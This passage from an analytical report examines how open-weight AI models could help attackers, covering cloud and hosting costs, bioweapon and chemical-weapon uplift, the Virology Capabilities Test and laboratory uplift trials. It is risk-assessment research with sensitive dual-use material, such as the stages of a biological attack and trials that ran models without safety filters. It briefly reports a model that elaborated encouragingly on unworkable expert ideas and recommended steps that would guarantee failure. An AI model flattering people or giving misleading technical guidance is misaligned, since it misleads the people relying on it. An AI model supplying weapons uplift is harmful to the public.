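and more once it has to keep track of long conversations. Lambert's rough guess of $10,000 a day for a hundred chips works out at $100 per chip, which would make twenty of them about $2,000 a day. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve that, perhaps at some cost in quality.

Many recent models save computation by using only a small part of the network at a time. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each piece of text. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but all the parameters still have to be in memory, which takes at least four H200s if each parameter is stored in one byte.

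An attacker could rent the necessary hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers. A criminal with a stolen credit card could try the same, though the cloud company would have a customer record and might notice the fraud.

Paying for a hosted copy is easier still. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while in the other pair Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models on hosts other than their developers, so its actual costs may have been different.

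Low prices partly make up for lower ability when an attacker can afford to fail. For the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt, someone could make about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Repeated attempts help more with searching code for flaws than with attacking a live network, and they don't help at all with tasks the model can't do. If GLM-5.2 had no real chance of solving Irregular's long scenarios, its lower price would not have helped, because any extra attempts it allowed would also have failed.

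Newer open-weight models cost more than older ones but are still cheaper than their closed rivals. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 60 points each on its general index and the closed model Claude Opus 5 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 a task, Kimi K3 $0.84 and Opus 5 $2.34. The older GLM-5.2 had scored seven points less than GLM-5.3 and cost $0.44 a task.

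An attacker who wants to use a model without supervision has to find a host that doesn't care how it is used, or rent or buy the hardware to run it. For the largest models, that hardware is beyond most amateurs, but a given level of ability needs less hardware every year. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba runs on a model with only 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, slightly above Claude Opus 4. A model of that size fits easily in the memory of a single H200 GPU.

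## Biological and chemical weapons: what the literature gives and what it leaves out

Anyone can now download a model that outscores virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. People who think releasing such a model adds little risk argue that it contains no secret information. These claims can both be true, because a virologist can use a method published in a journal in ways that someone who has never worked in a laboratory can't.

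### Four meanings of "available"

People who say the knowledge is already available may mean that scientists have published it, that a novice could find it, that a novice could tell correct versions from wrong ones, or that a novice could put it into practice. Evidence that it has been published does little to show that a novice could put it into practice.

The claim that the necessary information is already public has the best support. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Peppin and colleagues quote, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided nothing beyond what was on the internet. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. But the *International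 AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people who hold key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks keep it confidential to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how much of the necessary information is public.

Models probably make the clearest difference to whether a novice can find the information. Britain's AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A patient person might assemble something similar from published papers, but fewer people would succeed that way than with a model. The commission's statement is about whether the information is new, not whether a novice can find it.

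It is less clear that models help novices judge what they find. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the scholar of past weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when it is giving them bad advice. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, the model often elaborated encouragingly on unworkable ideas that experts proposed, and one evaluator noted that it recommended steps that would guarantee failure. The literature also contains errors, so a novice who relies on it alone has a similar problem. A novice could compare answers from several models, though models trained on the same papers may make the same mistakes.

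An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, that an error in any of them ruins it, and that a model gets each step right 95% of the time. A novice who follows the model exactly has a sound plan with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

An expert who catches and corrects half of the errors raises the reliability of each step to 97.5% and the chance of a sound plan to about 60%. If a newer model is right 99% of the time, the novice's chance rises to 82%, even if the novice is no more skilled. The difficulty of spotting bad advice is therefore a real obstacle with an unreliable model, but it becomes much smaller as the model becomes more reliable.

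The example also suggests that trained people could be the first to benefit. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that two of the five possible biological misuses of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved researchers seeking help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of potentially dangerous research associated with state actors, not as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. Such researchers can already find and judge information, so studies of novices provide little evidence of what a model adds to trained researchers' work.

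### From intent to release

Whether a novice could carry out a plan depends on the stage of the attack. Policy reports divide attacks into stages differently, and Chin's simplest version has only design, production and release. The table, drawn from several of these reports, gives a rough picture for biological weapons.

| Stage | Written information | What else an attacker may lack |
|---|---|---|
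| Forming the intention | Hardly matters | Few people want mass casualties |
| Choosing an agent | Plentiful | Little |
| Obtaining it | Plentiful | A dangerous sample, or a supplier willing to provide the materials |
| Producing it | Much of it public | Practical skill and suitable equipment |
| Scaling up and stabilising it | Probably scarcer | A range of specialists, equipment and time |
| Testing and releasing it | Probably scarcer | Practical skill and a way to avoid detection |

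Information is probably scarcer at the later stages because medical researchers have good reasons to publish how they study a virus, but few to publish how to turn one into a weapon. Most studies of AI focus on the early stages. According to Hindustan Times, no study has examined whether AI could help someone maintain production long enough to make a weapon on a large scale.

A failure at a late stage can waste all the earlier work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the American and Soviet programmes both sometimes had contamination they couldn't overcome and agents that failed partway through development. According to investigations that Chin cites, the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters, by contrast, had the necessary knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment.

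These examples concern weapons that have to reach each victim directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that engineered pathogens, unlike conventional weapons, can reproduce and spread globally. An attacker with a contagious agent might therefore need less large-scale production and dispersal, so the difficulty of those stages is less reassuring about a pandemic than about anthrax. The attacker would still have to obtain and produce the agent.

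Even where materials are the main obstacle, information can matter. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a written test of hazardous knowledge, gives three reasons. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get. Some knowledge helps people get around controls on materials. A successful attack may cause more harm if the attacker knows about more dangerous agents. The second reason partly explains why the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers screen synthetic DNA orders, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports.

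### What Soviet weapons makers couldn't write down

Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of state programmes that tacit knowledge is important. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on existing literature and interviews with former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a review from the Arms Control Association.

One of her main examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Even with these and the support of a superpower, the factory's staff took five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the original institute came to work with them. Adapting the protocol to the factory's equipment, staff and local conditions took three years of further experiments, and the resulting weapon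 differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also required its designers to visit the production site.

Ouagrham-Gormley infers that a protocol records only part of what its writers know. Individual scientists have habits that make an experiment work, and they may not notice them. A team can have knowledge that no single member has, which is lost when the team breaks up. Organisations also have ways of working that help or hinder learning. At best, a chatbot could provide the part of this knowledge that people have put into words.

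*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan, similarly finds that money, recipes and equipment are not enough. It supports her reading of the history, but adds less than a case from another country would because it draws on the same programme.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that covert programmes have the most difficulty learning because they restrict how knowledge spreads among their own members. An open-weight model could relieve part of this problem, because someone running it privately can discuss a failed experiment without telling a colleague, a supplier or a company that keeps records. The model wouldn't replace hands-on training, but it would reduce the number of people who had to know the secret.

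The Soviet cases are a limited guide to terrorism. Military planners wanted a weapon they could produce reliably in quantity, and a terrorist group might settle for something much cruder. The Soviet Union also eventually succeeded, which suggests that persistence and trial and error can make up for missing knowledge. The Stepnogorsk staff had no AI model, so their five-year struggle doesn't show how much of the visiting team's work a model could do. Ouagrham-Gormley would expect it to do little, because its instructions would only be words. She recommends observing scientists who use AI in real experiments to see where it helps and where it fails.

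### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted both chemical and biological attacks in the 1990s, which makes it an unusually useful case. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed its programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the interview project, describes the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near targets that included the Japanese parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody appears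 to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

The cult's anthrax programme also failed. It used a vaccine strain, and Bleek thinks the most likely reason for the failure is that the cult never obtained a dangerous one. Its homemade sprayer also worked badly. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody appears to have been harmed.

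The cult's chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the biological and chemical programmes by saying that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The cult's chief biologist was trained to work with viruses, not bacteria. The equipment and materials for sarin were also easy to buy at the time.

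Bleek calls the cult's failure with biological weapons "over determined", meaning that several obstacles would each probably have been enough to stop it. If so, removing one of them would have achieved little. This is a good reason not to expect much from a model that helps at only one stage, but the argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, which might help at several stages at once.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot would have changed the outcome. It might have recognised contamination from a description, and would probably have known more about bacteria than the cult's virologist. But a chatbot can't help much with an organisation that ignores its own test results. The cult's members tested the botulinum liquid on mice, saw no toxic effects and sprayed it anyway. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, and shelved the programmes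 several times for fear of the police.

Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, so a more competent group might get further. He also points out that the cult kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures. A group that persistent would have plenty of time to ask a model what had gone wrong.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

Some researchers think this history is falsely reassuring. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. RAND published the final version of the paper on 31 December 2025.

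Brent and McKelvey's argument begins with a strict definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can easily express, which the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out. By this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Brent and McKelvey divide what people usually call tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. They argue that people can describe these abilities in words, and so a language model can teach them.

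Brent and McKelvey's main case study is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. Following instructions was not enough, so he chose between alternatives, solved unexpected problems and kept detailed notes. They assert that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use with animal viruses. They also review earlier attempts to document how scientists construct viruses, to show that text can convey such work.

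Finally, they questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they treat as a test case for other viruses. They concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. One was the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and the others were the closed models ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Breivik's case is weaker evidence about biology than it seems. He worked with chemicals, and Aum's experience suggests that a determined group can succeed with chemicals and still fail with living organisms. We also can't tell from one success how many people tried something similar and failed. Breivik succeeded without an AI model. If a motivated amateur can already learn complex technical work from the internet, the baseline risk is higher than scholars of tacit knowledge suppose, but an AI model may add less to it.

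The conversations with models have a different limitation, because they tested the models' guidance but not whether a novice could use it. Brent and McKelvey could recognise a correct answer, but a novice might not, and would still have to carry out the instructions. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting its genetic material into cells and hoping. A laboratory trial that gave novices AI help found no significant overall benefit, although newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested.

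Ouagrham-Gormley objects to definitions of tacit knowledge like Brent and McKelvey's, though she doesn't name them. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, especially when they work side by side, but says they can't do this with all of it. If she is right, Brent and McKelvey have shown that models can teach the part people can put into words, but not whether lacking the rest would stop a novice.

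Many people use "tacit knowledge" more broadly than this definition allows, to mean anything that textbooks leave out, including tips that an experienced colleague could explain in a minute. Models may have learned many of these tips from online discussions and laboratory manuals. According to a Belfer Center analysis, models and open-source biological tools can help users troubleshoot and can replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. AI may therefore be able to supply some of what scientific papers leave out.

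Brent and McKelvey's findings also complicate the case for holding back the latest open-weight models. If Llama 3.1 405B could guide someone through the test case in 2024, attackers have been able to download a model with that ability for about two years. A new release would add risk only by giving better guidance, such as by making fewer errors or diagnosing problems that Llama couldn't. The added risk could still be large, as the 20-step plan example suggests, but Brent and McKelvey didn't measure it.

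### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and what to do next, and some include images of laboratory situations. According to Reflection AI, the test covers methods that could have harmful uses but excludes explicitly hazardous material.

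About three dozen leading virologists answered questions from the test in their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts tested in the same format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult a language model or a colleague.

The scores look lower than most people would expect because each question has between four and ten statements, and the person has to identify every correct one. Random guessing succeeds once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The third column of the table shows roughly how often someone must judge a single statement correctly to get each score, assuming six statements per question and independent mistakes.

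| Who took the test | Score | Single statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22% | 78% |
| Novices with AI help | 28% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight), 2025 | 39% | 85% |
| OpenAI's o3 (closed), 2025 | 44% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), 2026 | 50.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam (open-weight), 2026 | 52% | 90% |
| Leading models in May 2026 | 55–61% | 91–92% |

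The 2025 model scores come from eWeek, which also reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. Reflection AI published the 2026 scores for open-weight models. The figure for novices and the May 2026 range come from Hindustan Times, which says the range is on a par with teams of top virologists. Because these scores come from different sources, small differences between them mean little.

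A model that judges 90% of statements correctly makes fewer than half as many mistakes as an average expert who judges 78% correctly. That doesn't mean the model knows twice as much, but it is a substantial advantage when one wrong choice can ruin weeks of work.

Open-weight models have clearly improved. Their best scores in 2026 are well above o3's in 2025, though still a few points below the closed frontier of May 2026. SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had scored higher on the test than any other model the organisation had examined, so the frontier has probably moved again.

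Refusals can hide part of the gap between open-weight and closed models. SecureBio found that two closed models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a closed model looks weaker than it is compared with an open-weight model that answers everything. But someone choosing a model for misuse can't use an answer the model won't give, so the score that counts refusals as wrong may be the more relevant one.

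Another of these tests, on human pathogens, suggests that leading models now perform similarly on written questions. Reflection AI tested 13 models, and all scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five.

Models differ more on research tasks. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks based on recent biomedical studies. With access to the studies' data and software tools, the open-weight models passed 70% on average and the closed models 89%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 95%. The benchmark had only 25 tasks, all done on a computer, but the results suggest that open-weight models still trail in this kind of work even though they do well on virology questions.

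The virologists' low scores suggest that the test doesn't fully measure the ability to do virology experiments. Presumably most of them can do such experiments successfully, or they wouldn't be leading experts. They have hands-on skill, colleagues and the chance to try again, none of which counts on a written test. Someone who scores 22% may therefore still be able to do the work, and a model's score of 52% doesn't show that it can enable somebody else to do it.

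The test is also easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, because the question writer has already noticed that something is wrong and picked out the details that matter. A novice has to do both before asking for help. The novices with AI help scored only 28%, less than the 2025 models scored alone, which suggests that people can fail to use much of a model's knowledge even when somebody else has written the question.

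Still, the test weakens one common argument for the safety of open weights. If virologists need troubleshooting knowledge that isn't in textbooks, and a downloadable model answers questions about it better than they do, then the gap between public information and expert advice has narrowed. The test can't show whether a novice with good advice could carry out a successful experiment.

### Why chemistry needs its own assessment

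Policy documents often discuss chemical and biological weapons together, but a model's help may matter more for one than the other. Chemical weapons have a longer record of use, from the First World War onwards, and chemists have studied the main agents for decades. Danzig's comparison suggests that written instructions help a trained chemist more than they help a biologist. A nerve agent, unlike a pathogen, doesn't have to be kept alive or free of competing organisms.

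Chemical knowledge is more available than biological knowledge in the four senses of "available". Information is widely published, and a person with suitable training can use more of it without a mentor, so an open-weight model can add less for trained people. This may not hold for novices, because Danzig's remark applies only to people who are "appropriately trained", and a model might supply some of that training. Breivik's bomb is better evidence about chemistry than about biology, since it involved an untrained person doing difficult chemistry. But he managed with the internet, so it is still uncertain how much a model would add.

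Materials are a bigger obstacle than they were for Aum. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, two years after the subway attack. Its members must declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept inspections, and many governments restrict exports of precursors, the ingredients for making an agent. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls on weapons materials delay purchases and force a covert programme to buy from several sources whose products may not suit its needs, and that the extra experimentation exposes gaps in its knowledge. A capable model might help fill some of those gaps, but it can't supply the chemicals.

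The possible harm is also smaller. Aum's two sarin attacks killed 20 people, and a chemical agent doesn't spread from one victim to the next as an infection does. Suppose a release raised the chance that a chemical attack on that scale would succeed by one in 100. With one attempt a year, it would cause

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 expected deaths a year

A pandemic that killed 10 million people would add the same expected harm if the release raised its chance by only one in 50 million, which is why a modest but plausible chemical risk can receive less attention than a remote biological one. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026, and they were more worried about biological threats that could cause pandemics than about chemical attacks, according to Bettelheim and Owens. A chemical attack may still be more likely, and Aum has shown that a private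 group can carry one out.

There is little direct evidence about AI's effect on chemical attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the best-known result, a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues in which a model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. But the model was a specialised system for designing molecules, not a chatbot, and an attacker would still have to turn a proposed molecule into a weapon. Attackers also have little need for new agents because the known ones are deadly enough, except perhaps to avoid controls written for older chemicals.

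Trials of AI help have concentrated on biology, and there seems to be no comparable published trial in chemistry. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss retrained the model for biology and cybersecurity but not for chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report* finds growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, for novices and experts alike, but says the real-world effect remains unclear, partly because of secrecy and bans on testing. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, warn that AI could enable more sophisticated weapons but say it could also improve detection and crisis response. They discuss all four kinds of weapon together, so their warning gives little guidance on how much an open-weight model would help someone planning a chemical attack.

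## What trials of AI help in biology have measured

Uplift trials test how well people can use the information a model provides. In most trials, participants wrote plans or answered questions. In a few, novices did laboratory work, and the results were much less striking.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose participants by their training or experience in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required at least one university-level course in a relevant area of biology but excluded people who had finished a degree in that area.

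The researchers then usually assign people to groups at random, so that any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. The control group typically has the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other group has the internet and one or more models. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift over the internet, but the internet is only one of the baselines that matter for an open-weight release.

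Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use substitutes. In a planning trial, participants write a plan that nobody carries out, and experts grade it, ideally without knowing which participants had access to a model. In a laboratory trial, participants do harmless work that requires similar skills. Researchers learn little about the model if this work is so easy that most of the control group succeeds without it, or so hard that hardly anyone in either group succeeds.

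The number of successes in a trial affects its statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. If a model doubles novices' chance of success from 20% to 40%, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the model doubles their chance from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 430 people in each group, and a trial with only 80 would usually find no significant difference.

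Researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one gets as well as who finishes. But partial progress is weaker evidence of danger than finishing, because an attacker gains little from a half-finished weapon.

### Written plans and computer tasks

Two trials published in early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. In one, RAND asked 15 teams (45 people) to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two models as well. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The teams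 used the public versions of the models, so refusals may have held them back.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, using a research version that refused fewer requests than the public one. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that trained people benefit more.

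Anthropic's later trials with novices found that models helped more. In March 2025 the company reported that participants had done somewhat better with a model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the trial for Claude Opus 4, published that May, found "notable uplift" in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. That trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to strengthen the model's safeguards. Trials before 2026 were often tiny, with as few as eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could change the average a lot.

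*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the clearest large effect. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, ran the study with SecureBio and published it in February 2026. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of tasks, the longest allowing up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields like English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one computing task, with or without models. The models available included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

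Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. The gain varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models |
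|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Designing DNA fragments on a computer | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | – |

The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than it should, because the experts had so little time per question. The results in the first two rows also come from only ten people, although each answered many questions.

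For the task in the last row, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper that documents the method, and the models then gave them no advantage. This matters for the argument about published literature, because it suggests that much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source. But this is only one task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, some models refused to help, and the models hadn't been given the paper. A novice in real life would also have to know which paper to look for.

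In a larger trial led by Amazon researchers and published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues found much less uplift. To test an unnamed model before its release, they asked 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned with internet search alone. The next day, 45 of those 90 revised their plans with the model. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model then graded every stage.

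The biology plans showed no "material" uplift. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the many measures tested, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A real but modest benefit could fail this demanding standard. The absolute scores are more reassuring. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the biology plans made with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing the 100 or more casualties that the scenario called for.

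Only the radiological plans met the standard, and the developers then trained the model further and strengthened its filters until radiological plans no longer met it. The study is also the closest thing to a published uplift trial in chemistry. The model helped people improve the operational side of existing chemical plans, though not enough to count as material help, and it didn't improve the science.

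Trained biologists seem to gain more from recent models. Anthropic reported that PhD-level experts did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with a model averaged 64% on a planning task, compared with 37% for those without, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic ran these trials on its own models, and outsiders haven't repeated them.

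### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common exercise that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

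On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still favour its users by at least this much about 26% of the time. On the second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded. (The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two.)

Experts briefly helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups. The task may also have been too easy to reveal much uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the findings show ways AI can uplift novices, but Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with uplift. They think such studies will rarely be large enough for formal statistics and should focus on how people use the models.

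The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger and was designed to produce formal statistics. A researcher who helped run it says in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the aim was to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

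The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The other two tested basic liquid handling and measuring genetic material.

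The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Participants with access to AI models could use the latest ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

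Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without them, or 6.6%. The models did seem to help with parts of the work:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

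Only the last of the three differences was statistically significant. The group with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, more people reached the step with models than without.

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 85%. This is a reasonable way to use limited data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the result they had planned to report.

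Gains on individual tasks could compound over a long project, but the statistical model that estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on each task put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the three tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 times on each would make success at all three 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely. One likely reason the estimate is lower is that the tasks weren't independent, since people who were good at one tended to be good at the others.

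### What so few completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so one more or fewer in either group would noticeably change the comparison. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to complete it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices can finish with the internet alone, the data are consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 17% for novices with models.

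When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts were much too high. They implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.1 and 2.3, which the trial does not rule out, because both ratios fall inside its confidence interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding in the internet group, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

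The result is stronger evidence against very large effects. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The 2025 models probably gave novices much less uplift than that. However, the link between a laboratory result and an outbreak is the forecasters' judgement, and nobody has measured it.

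About 95% of the participants who had AI models failed to finish in eight weeks, although they were given a working laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to obtain these and combine the tasks into one project, and the trial required neither. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks. Five novices also finished without AI, so a small minority of beginners can apparently learn this kind of work from websites and videos, and lack of skill was not a complete barrier even before models could help.

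### Why novices gain less in the laboratory

A novice can often succeed in a written test by copying the model's answer. In the study led by Scale AI, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants would have scored higher if they had copied more. Laboratory work requires someone to carry out the advice, and a video may show how to do that better than text. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model.

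Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials, the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist on their equipment. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but participants still complained that they had to search through long answers.

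As the trial went on, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without models became more convinced that they would have helped. One possible explanation is that participants used the models badly. For example, four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that bad use wasn't the reason, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

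Time may also explain some of the gap. Most written tasks lasted hours, so a quick answer from a model was a large advantage. In the laboratory, the internet group had eight weeks to find the same information. If models mainly save time, they will help an attacker in a hurry more than one who can wait.

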